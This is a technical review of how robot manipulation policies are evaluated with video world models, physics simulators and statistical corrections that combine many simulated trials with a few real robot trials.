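RoboART uses only images from the start of a trial, so it can't show a robot dropping a cup halfway through. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) generate the rest of the trial as well. They fine-tuned Veo 2, Google's video generator, on recordings of robots. The model takes the current camera images and a planned sequence of robot poses, and generates what the robot's four cameras would show next. The policy uses the generated images to plan its next movements, and this repeats until the video is 8 seconds long. A person then watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

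For tests of a changed scene, an image editor alters the first image from the overhead camera. A separate fine-tuned copy of Veo 2 generates the other three camera views from the edited image, and the trial starts from these four views.

The team compared the simulator with more than 1,600 trials on physical two-armed robots. Under normal conditions, the simulator ranked eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy accurately, but the success rates it predicted were too low. The team then tested the best version with four kinds of change: a coloured cloth as the background, a small soft toy on the table, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object to pick up. The simulator predicted that the toys would harm performance least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object most. These predictions broadly matched the physical trials, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06.

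This is encouraging but limited evidence. If the correlation is based on just the four kinds of change, chance alone would produce one at least this strong about 14% of the time. The MMRV is above zero, so the simulator ranked at least one pair of the four in the wrong order. If it misordered only one pair, the real success rates in that pair differed by about 12 points.

The videos can also show why a policy fails. When the instruction named an unfamiliar pink brush, the simulated robot reached for a banana instead. A developer could respond by collecting demonstrations with a wider range of objects.

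Evaluators can also generate scenes that would be dangerous to set up. In one generated video, the robot is told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touches a person's hand. In another, the robot closes a laptop with scissors still lying on it. A physical robot behaved the same way in both scenes when they were recreated with props. These examples show that the simulator can reveal real problems, but not how many it misses.

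### Can a video model show failures?

Video models learn mostly from successful demonstrations, so they may show a robot succeeding when its actions should have failed. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model called HF-WM to correct this. They altered the actions from successful recordings, for example by opening the gripper too early. No real video shows what would have happened next, so the model generated several candidates. Two automatic scorers rated how well each video matched the actions and obeyed basic physics, and the model learned to produce videos with higher ratings. Before this training, it sometimes showed a released cup hanging in the air.

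Tu and colleagues checked whether generated videos follow the robot's actions by estimating the actions from each video and comparing them with the real ones. With OSCAR, an earlier video model, the error was 0.445 for successful trials and 0.712 for failed ones. With HF-WM, it was 0.328 and 0.336, so HF-WM followed the robot's actions in failed trials almost as closely as in successful ones.

A further test of HF-WM used six policies with physical results from RoboArena, with 90 matched sessions for each policy and 540 in total. GPT-5 judged from the generated videos whether the robot had succeeded. The resulting success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and an average error of 2.41 percentage points. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) was 0.002. It came from a single ranking error, a predicted tie between two policies whose real results differed by one success in 90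 ($\tfrac16 \times \tfrac1{90} \approx 0.002$).

These are the strongest results for a video model here, but the test was easier than predicting performance in a new condition. HF-WM received the first image and the policy's sequence of actions, apparently recorded during the physical trial. It had to predict the effects of those actions, but it didn't have to supply realistic images for the policy to react to. The actions may also reveal the outcome. For example, an arm that returns to the same spot three times has probably failed to pick something up.

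To predict how a policy will perform with the object in a new position, an evaluator would have to run it on generated images, as Choromanski and colleagues did. If an image shows the cup 2 centimetres too far left, the policy reaches for the wrong place, and the rest of the video is generated from that mistaken movement. HF-WM's 2.41-point error therefore may not hold in untested conditions.

### Running the policy in a physics simulator

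In a physics simulator, the evaluator sets the position of every object and camera, and the software calculates forces and collisions. The main difficulty is making the images and the robot's movements realistic enough for a policy trained on physical robots.

Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, build the simulated scene from a scan of a real one:

1. Someone films the scene for two to five minutes, with a printed board in view to set the scale.
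2. Software represents the scene as a large number of small coloured disks, a technique called Gaussian splatting. It can then draw the scene from different viewpoints.
3. The software also extracts a solid surface, so that the physics engine can calculate collisions.
4. A separate scan of the robot provides disks that move with the arm's joints. This takes one scan per type of robot.
5. An image-to-3D generator creates the objects from photographs, and the user places them in the scene.

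Reconstructing a scene takes about half an hour of computing time, and arranging the objects usually takes less than five minutes. The simulated success rates had an average correlation of 0.9 with paired physical trials and 0.98 with the policies' RoboArena scores.

Jain and colleagues got better agreement after briefly fine-tuning the policies on simulated demonstrations. These can come from other scenes and tasks, because they serve to adapt the policy to simulated images. But the evaluator then tests a slightly different policy from the one that will run on the robot. If fine-tuning changes the policy's sensitivity to viewpoint, the simulated map will be wrong about viewpoint.

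REALM, the simulated benchmark by Sedlacek and colleagues, focuses on making the simulated robot move like the real one. In an uncalibrated simulator, the same commands can move the arm along a different path than in reality. The team replayed three recorded movements and adjusted 14 settings for friction and inertia in the arm's joints until the simulated joint angles matched the recorded ones.

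They then ran three VLAs on seven tasks with five kinds of change, in nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated trials. The correlations were strong overall and for each kind of change. Correlations for each kind of change are closer to what an evaluator of a factor space needs than a single correlation over the whole benchmark. If the trials were spread evenly, though, there were only six to eight pairs for each combination of model, task and change, which is too few to show whether the simulator is accurate for any one combination.

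RoboLab, the NVIDIA benchmark, uses scenes that people or language models build from a library of objects. Yang and colleagues compared its results with RoboArena's for the four policies that had scores on both. The policies ranked in the same order, but a random order would match one time in 24, and the two lowest RoboLab success rates were close, at 5.0% and 3.4%. The Pearson correlation was only 0.68, perhaps partly because RoboArena's scores are ratings from head-to-head comparisons, which don't necessarily increase linearly with success rates. The comparison used overall scores, so it can't confirm RoboLab's finding that policies tolerate a moved external camera better than a moved wrist camera.

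### A high correlation can hide a large local error

A good overall correlation between simulated and physical results can hide a serious mistake. The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the company X Square Robot, for example, rebuilt eight physical tasks in simulation and ran one policy on both versions. Across all eight tasks, the correlation was 0.84 for progress scores and 0.74 for success rates. On the five easier tasks alone, it was 0.99 and 0.96.

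The policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of physical trials but never in simulation. When it misplaced the glasses, their legs could fold, and the policy couldn't continue. An evaluator who relied on the simulator would have concluded that the policy couldn't do the task.

Similar success rates in simulation and on the physical robot can also hide different behavior. The policy succeeded at putting a spoon in a bowl in all physical trials and 80% of simulated ones. It picked up the spoon on the first attempt on the physical robot, but needed about ten attempts in nearly every simulated trial. With a shorter time limit, the two success rates could have been very different.

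Correlations across policies can hide errors even more completely. Suppose four policies always fail when a cup is in one corner of the table, a position that makes up 10% of the test conditions. The simulator is accurate everywhere else but treats the corner like any other position.

| Policy | Real success outside the corner | Real success in the corner | Real average | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
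| A | 80% | 0% | 72% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 0% | 54% | 60% |
| C | 40% | 0% | 36% | 40% |
| D | 20% | 0% | 18% | 20% |

The simulator is wrong by 80 points for policy A in the corner, even though the correlation is 1, the MMRV is 0 and the average error is only 5 points. Adding more policies wouldn't reveal this error if they all fail in the corner too.

The correlation also depends on which policies are compared. It tends to be high when they range from very good to very bad, because even a crude simulator can distinguish them. Two versions of the same policy from consecutive weeks of training are much harder to rank.

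Checking a simulator's accuracy at a particular pose or viewpoint requires physical trials in that condition. Estimating a success rate to within about 20 percentage points takes 15 to 25 trials, so checking every configuration would require the very trials the simulator is meant to avoid. Comparing simulated and physical success rates averaged over small regions, such as one corner of the table with one camera, takes fewer trials than checking each configuration. A few physical trials can also help correct a simulator's estimate statistically.

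### Contact, timing and the judge

Stand-ins are least reliable when the robot touches something. A small error in friction or gripper shape can determine whether an object slips. In X2Real, the simulated arms follow real movements to within millimetres, but the policy still struggled to grasp a spoon. Video models also make errors during contact. In one video from Choromanski and colleagues, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another one.

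The Veo simulator and X2Real both gave success rates that were too low, while a video model trained mainly on successes may give rates that are too high, so an evaluator can't add the same correction to every prediction. The size of the error may also change from one condition to the next, for instance because a cup near the edge of the table needs a more awkward grasp.

Simulated trials can also leave out the time a model takes to respond. X Square Robot tested GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller and paused the simulation while the model computed each decision, which took more than 30 seconds. Astra succeeded in 36% of trials in unseen conditions, slightly more than the company's own robot policy. In a trial on a physical robot, objects such as a rolling ball would keep moving during that time. The Veo simulator has a different time limitation, since its 8-second videos are too short for many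 household tasks.

Somebody or something also has to decide whether each simulated trial succeeded. A physics simulator records where every object is, so a simple program can check whether the spoon is in the bowl. With a generated video, a person or another AI model has to judge from the images. If a judge misses a share $a$ of successes and wrongly accepts a share $b$ of failures, a policy with a true success rate $s$ gets a score of

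$$s(1-a) + (1-s)\,b.$$

With $a = 10\%$ and $b = 5\%$, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time scores 73%, and one that succeeds 10% of the time scores 13.5%. If the judge's error rates are the same for every policy, the score rises linearly with $s$, so the two correlate perfectly and the correlation can't be used to detect the judge's errors.

The judge's errors are more misleading if their rate depends on the condition. If a large toy partly hides the bowl and the judge now marks 40% of successes as failures, the score for the 80% policy drops from 73% to 49%, even though the policy succeeds just as often as before. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that the toy distracts the robot.

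In the HF-WM test, errors by the video model and by GPT-5 could also cancel out. If ten of a policy's 90 sessions were false successes and ten were false failures, its predicted success rate would be exactly right, but more than a fifth of the verdicts would be wrong. Evaluators can check the judge separately by having it score real videos with known outcomes. These videos should cover each condition the evaluators plan to test.

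### Which factors can each stand-in vary faithfully?

A stand-in may show a change but get its effects wrong. For example, image editors can turn a scene blue, but the edits in RoboART didn't change the objects' shadows as real lighting would. The table shows what each kind of stand-in can do for some of the main factors.

| Factor | Edited images | Video model | Physics simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
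| Background, extra objects | Easy to change; tested against physical trials | Easy to change; tested against physical trials | Easy to change if suitable 3D models exist |
| Lighting | Colour changes easily, but shadows may be wrong | Depends on the editor; not among the changes tested with Veo | Adjustable, but a scanned scene keeps the light from the scan |
| Object position | Needs a matching edit in every camera image | Needs a correct first image and accurate contact afterwards | Exact |
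| Camera viewpoint | Needs a new image of the whole scene | Needs a model that can generate the new view | Exact, within the area that a scan covers |
| Table height | Tested with one new height | Not among the changes tested with Veo | Exact |
| Object mass, friction | Impossible if the change isn't visible | No direct control | Adjustable, but someone has to know the real values |

A physics simulator is usually the best choice for testing object positions and camera viewpoints because the evaluator can set both precisely. If the evaluator moves a cup 15 centimetres to the left, every camera shows it in the same new place. RoboART edits each camera's image separately, so a new object's position may not match across views. An anomaly detector can still flag these images as unfamiliar, but possibly because of the mismatch rather than the new object.

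None of RoboART's twelve conditions moved a camera, and only the new table height changed the geometry of the scene. Choromanski and colleagues varied the objects' starting positions in their normal trials, but object position and camera viewpoint weren't among the four changes they tested separately. Their results are good evidence for backgrounds and distractors, but they don't show that Veo would accurately predict how a policy's performance varies with an object's position on the table.

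Exact control over a simulated scene doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. X2Real can vary the camera and the table height, but the team compared it with reality only in a replica of one green-screen booth, which doesn't test whether it predicts the effect of a higher table. Simulators built from scans are also limited by what was filmed. If nobody filmed the back of a cupboard, a simulated camera on that side may show gaps or smears.

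Researchers disagree about whether video models will replace physics simulators. Jain and colleagues found that the open video models they tried in 2025 modelled physical interactions too poorly to estimate a policy's performance. Sedlacek and colleagues say such models also lack fine control over mass, pose and lighting. By contrast, Choromanski and colleagues argue that physics simulators need a realistic 3D model of every object and struggle with cloth and liquids. RoboLab, for instance, covers only rigid objects.

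HF-WM's results suggest that the objection about physical interactions is getting weaker. The lack of control is a bigger problem for mapping a factor space. An evaluator who asks an image editor to move a cup "slightly to the left" doesn't know whether it moved 3 centimetres or 8, so they can't match the result to a specific cup position. A simulator could supply an accurate first image for the video model to continue from, but the evaluator would still have to check the combination against physical trials.

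## How can a few robot trials correct a simulator's estimate?

A simulator can run a policy from thousands of configurations, but its average score may be wrong. Trials on the robot give real scores, but only for a few dozen configurations. An evaluator can run some configurations both in simulation and on the robot, then use the differences in score to correct the simulator's average. This works with any simulator, however poor, but it reduces the number of robot trials needed only if the simulator predicts which individual trials go well.

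### The basic estimate

The evaluator draws $N$ configurations at random from the conditions of interest and runs them in the simulator. Then the evaluator draws another $n$ from the same conditions and runs each of these in the simulator and on the robot. If $g(x)$ is the simulated score at configuration $x$ and $y_i$ is the real score at $x_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g(x'_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i - g(x_i)\bigr].$$

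Suppose a policy succeeds in 50% of 2,000 simulated trials. On 100 further configurations, it succeeds 55 times in simulation and 70 times on the robot. The difference is 15 percentage points, and adding it to the original 50% gives an estimate of 65%. This is lower than the 70% from the robot trials alone because the policy also succeeded more often on these configurations in simulation, which suggests that they were easier than usual.

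The estimate is unbiased. Both sets of configurations come from the same distribution, so the two simulated averages have the same expected value and cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu] = \mathbb{E}[g] + \mathbb{E}[y] - \mathbb{E}[g] = \mathbb{E}[y].$$

This method doesn't require $g$ to be accurate. If every simulated trial succeeds, the first term is 100%, the correction subtracts the failure rate observed on the real robot, and the result is the plain average of the robot trials.

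### Why the simulator has to be right trial by trial

The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(g)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(y-g)}{n}.$$

More simulation runs reduce the first term, but only more robot trials reduce the second. The estimate therefore improves on robot trials alone only if the differences $y-g$ vary less than the real scores.

A simulator can predict a policy's average success rate correctly and still make the estimate worse than using robot trials alone. For example, two simulators might both predict an average of 50% for a policy that really succeeds half the time. The first agrees with the robot on 90 of every 100 configurations and the second on only 50, as expected by chance. With 100 pairs and plentiful simulation, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points with the first simulator and 7.1 with the second, compared with 5 for the robot trials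 alone.

The relevant correlation is between one policy's real and simulated scores across configurations. It can be far lower than the correlations of 0.9 and above that simulator studies report for average scores across policies.

### How much the pairs are worth

An evaluator can limit the damage from a poor simulator by giving it less weight. In Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, this takes the form of multiplying every simulated score by a number $\beta$. Statisticians call a cheap, correlated quantity in this role a control variate. The best weight is

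$$\beta = \frac{N}{N+n}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y,g)}{\operatorname{Var}(g)},$$

which gives a variance of

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between paired scores. With plentiful simulation, the variance falls by the factor $1-\rho^2$, so $n$ pairs are worth $n/(1-\rho^2)$ robot trials.

| Correlation of paired scores | Worth of 100 pairs with unlimited simulation | Worth of 100 pairs with 200 extra simulated configurations |
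|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 robot trials | 106 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 120 |
| 0.8 | 278 | 174 |
| 0.9 | 526 | 217 |

The simulator that agreed with the robot 90% of the time has a correlation of 0.8.

The policy's randomness also limits the correlation. Suppose a policy succeeds half the time, and the variance in its outcomes is 0.15 between configurations and 0.10 from chance within them. A simulator that gave the exact success rate for every configuration would still have a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.15/0.25} \approx 0.77$ with single robot trials, so 100 pairs would give an estimate at most as precise as one from 250 robot trials alone. If the simulator ran each configuration once, with its own independent randomness, the correlation would drop to 0.6 and the equivalent number of trials to 156. Averaging several simulated runs per configuration therefore improves the estimate without requiring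 more robot trials.

*Sim2Val* reports a large reduction in variance in one case and almost none in another. For cars at intersections, Luo and colleagues compared the distance to the nearest vehicle in real drives and in simulated reconstructions of the same drives. Using 138 of these pairs and 781 extra simulated drives reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Reaching the same variance with real drives alone would have taken 807 of them. For a four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.07, and 200 pairs with 400 extra simulations reduced the variance by only 0.3%.

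The team then used 50 of the robot's 200 pairs to train a network that predicts the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6%. The paper equates this gain with running 38% more real tests. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of trials, about 6% more tests is the better estimate. The 38% figure also seems to leave out the pairs used for training.

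### Estimating the weight from few pairs

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate $\beta$ from the same few pairs. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed scores and unlimited simulation, the weighted estimate beats robot trials alone only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 pairs and 0.10 for 100. Below it, misestimating the weight adds more error than the simulator removes.

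Using the same pairs to choose the weight and calculate the average also introduces a small bias and tends to make the confidence interval too narrow. To correct this, the evaluator can use cross-fitting, which means splitting the pairs in half, using each half to choose the weight for the other, and averaging the two results. Cross-fitting raises the threshold for 20 pairs to 0.35.

It is also hard to predict how precise an estimate the pairs will give. If 60 pairs show a correlation of 0.59, an approximate 95% interval for the true correlation is 0.40 to 0.73. At the lower end, 100 pairs give the same precision as about 118 robot trials alone, and at the upper end, about 217. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands and their evaluation, estimates that telling two correlations apart takes several hundred pairs.

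### A guarantee for small samples

The usual confidence intervals are approximations that improve as the sample grows, so they may be unreliable with only 60 robot trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) introduces SureSim, a method whose intervals are valid for any number of trials. At the 90% level used in the paper, the interval contains the policy's true average score in at least 90% of evaluations, however inaccurate the simulator is. This guarantee requires that scores lie between known limits and that all configurations are drawn independently from the same distribution.

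SureSim builds on prediction-powered inference, a general method for correcting many easily obtained predictions with a few true measurements. It gives each configuration a corrected score and then tests every possible average $m$. The evidence against $m$ starts at 1 and changes with each score, much as it does in N-SCORE, the method for comparing two policies. The interval contains every $m$ that the evidence does not rule out.

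The team tested the method on a Franka arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Software turned one photograph of each object into a 3D model for the simulator, and the team added over 2,100 models from a public library. One policy was trained from scratch to put a tomato on a plate and then tested on other objects. The other was π0, fine-tuned to put seven kinds of object in a box. To make the paired scores agree better, the team used the same random seeds in simulation and the real trials, and averaged 20 simulated runs from starting positions within a 2-centimetre square.

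The table gives averages over 100 random selections of 60 pairs, with scores from 0 to 1.

| | Tomato policy | π0, four starting positions | π0, three easier positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of paired scores | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Average real score | 0.246 | 0.825 | 0.983 |
| Average simulated score, same configurations | 0.188 | 0.820 | 0.932 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
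| Variance of the differences | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Robot evaluations saved | over 25% | over 20% | none |

A saving of 25% means that 60 pairs are as informative as 80 robot evaluations. For the tomato policy, each evaluation was an average of five trials, so 60 pairs took 300 robot trials. Based on the variances alone, 60 pairs would be as informative as about 115 evaluations. One likely reason the actual gain is smaller is that corrected scores can lie far outside the range from 0 to 1, which makes a guaranteed interval wider.

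The two π0 columns differ only in whether the tests include a fourth, harder starting position. Without it, the correlation disappears. The simulator evidently predicted that this position was harder, but not which objects would be difficult at the other three. An evaluator could get much of the same benefit without a simulator by running an equal number of robot trials at each of the four positions, so that the hard one isn't overrepresented by chance.

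The correction also assumes that the real objects and the simulator's library come from a common distribution, which Badithela and colleagues acknowledge is only approximately true in their experiment. In the four-position test, π0 averaged 0.820 in simulation on copies of the real objects but 0.772 on the library objects. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.78, even though the robot trials averaged 0.825. If the library contains harder objects, the estimate is about 5 points too low for the kind of object tested on the robot. Badithela and colleagues call for large collections of real objects with matching 3D models. Until those exist, an evaluator should compare the two simulated averages before trusting the interval.

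The guarantee made a difference in tests on artificial data with known averages. As the amount of simulated data grew, the control-variate interval from *Sim2Val* sometimes missed the true value too often, while SureSim's intervals kept their stated coverage in every setting.

### Learning the link without pairs

Pairing requires the evaluator to recreate each real scene in the simulator, which isn't always possible. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, had a Franka arm stack a red cube on a green one, but without a motion-tracking system they couldn't measure exactly where the cubes were. They replaced the simulator's score with a prediction from a neural network:

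1. Train the network to predict success from a photograph of the starting scene, using 5,000 simulated trials of a different policy for the same task.
2. Divide 100 real trials into groups. For each group, fine-tune a copy of the network on the trials in all the other groups.
3. Use each copy to predict the results of the group it hasn't seen, and average the differences between real and predicted results.
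4. Arrange the cubes at random another 200 times, take a photograph each time without running the robot, and average the networks' predictions for these scenes.
5. Add the two averages.

This is the basic estimate with the network's prediction as $g(x)$. It is unbiased even though the training data came from another policy in a simulator, because each correction uses real trials that the network didn't train on. The variance was consistently lower than with the 100 real trials alone, and it tended to fall further with more groups, since each copy had more real data to train on. The method saves robot time but not necessarily labour, because someone still has to arrange 200 scenes by hand.

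The other tests of X4Val concern driving. In one, the team had already evaluated a policy on recordings from the United States and wanted to estimate its average error in Germany. They trained the network on the American results, adapted it to the German ones, and applied it to 86,848 German scenes that had no test results. The variance of the estimate fell by 15% to 20%, equivalent to running 18% to 25% more German tests. One of the comparisons used 10,515 German tests, so an evaluator with 50 trials in a new kitchen may not see the same gain.

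In the other driving test, the team had 1,000 results for each of five older versions of a policy and 200 for the newest. The older results helped cut the variance by 38.4%, so the 200 new tests gave about as precise an estimate as 325 would have alone. With only 257 extra scenes, even perfect predictions could have cut the variance by no more than 56%. A simpler method nearly tripled the variance when the weight $\beta$ was fixed at 1, but reduced it by about 34% when the weight was fitted.

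The main assumption Luo and colleagues state is that the real trials and extra scenes in the final estimate come from the conditions in which the policy will work. Training data can come from anywhere. Results from an old kitchen can make the estimate for a new one more precise, but they can't replace random trials in the new kitchen. The method's intervals are approximate, unlike SureSim's.

### Comparing policies

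Snyder and colleagues point out that methods for combining robot trials with simulation estimate one policy's performance and don't address comparisons between policies. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) notes that a ranking depends on the difference between the simulator's errors for two policies. In that respect, comparing policies can be easier than estimating one policy's performance, since a simulator that overrates both policies by 15 points still ranks them correctly.

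Choosing the best of many policies is riskier, because the winner is likely to be one whose simulated score is too high. If 20 policies are equally good and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the top simulated score will be about 9 points too high on average. The paper's method, RAVEL, therefore uses simulated results only to choose which policies to compare first, and uses only real trials to eliminate policies.

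### What the interval covers

All these intervals are for the policy's average score over the distribution from which the evaluator drew the real trials. Their guarantees don't apply to the policy's score at a particular viewpoint, in a failure region or under a different mix of conditions.

The simulator in the earlier example predicts 80% success everywhere, but the policy always fails in the corner, which makes up 10% of the conditions. With enough paired trials, the correction comes to −8 points, which brings the overall estimate to the correct 72%. But if an evaluator maps success rates by subtracting 8 points from every simulated score, the map will show 72% in the corner instead of zero.

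To get an interval for one viewpoint, the evaluator has to calculate the correction from pairs at that viewpoint. If 100 random pairs include 33 with the back-right camera, the standard error for that camera is about 1.7 times as large as for the whole space, assuming similar variation in the scores. A failure region that covers 5% of the space would contain about five pairs, too few for a useful correction. Calculating more intervals also makes it more likely that at least one is wrong. With separate 90% intervals for nine combinations of camera and table height, the chance that all nine are right may be as low as 39%. To raise that chance to 90%, the evaluator would need 98.8% intervals.

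If the same conditions occur in different but known proportions, as they do after a deliberate search for failures, the evaluator can reweight the pairs of simulated and real trials.

### Bounds under a stated shift

Some methods give guarantees for changed conditions, but the user has to say how large the change can be. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, assume that the real failure rate exceeds the one in the sampled conditions by at most $\alpha$. The upper limit on the real failure rate is then the ordinary limit plus $\alpha$. For 5 failures in 100 simulated trials, the ordinary 95% limit is 10.2%, so with $\alpha$ = 10 percentage points it becomes 20.2%. With 50 failures in 1,000 trials and the same $\alpha$, the upper limit is still 16.3%, because more simulation doesn't reduce $\alpha$. Vincent and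 colleagues admit that $\alpha$ may be hard to specify. Bounding the gap between the simulated and real failure rates is most of the problem the evaluator is trying to solve.

*PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) limits the change in the environments instead of the change in the failure rate. It trains policies with a guarantee for every distribution of environments within a chosen distance of the training distribution. If the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a limit of 0.14 nats allows conditions that made up 5% of the training distribution to make up as much as 20% of the new one. But the divergence is infinite if the new distribution includes anything that had zero probability in training, so this version of the guarantee cannot cover, for example, a table height that was impossible in training.

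The alternative is to run trials in the new conditions. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) uses a few trials in a new environment to calculate a lower limit on a policy's performance there, without assuming how that environment differs from the old one. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) uses such trials to test whether the policy does worse than in training. This test ignores changes that don't affect performance, such as a new wall colour that the policy handles well.
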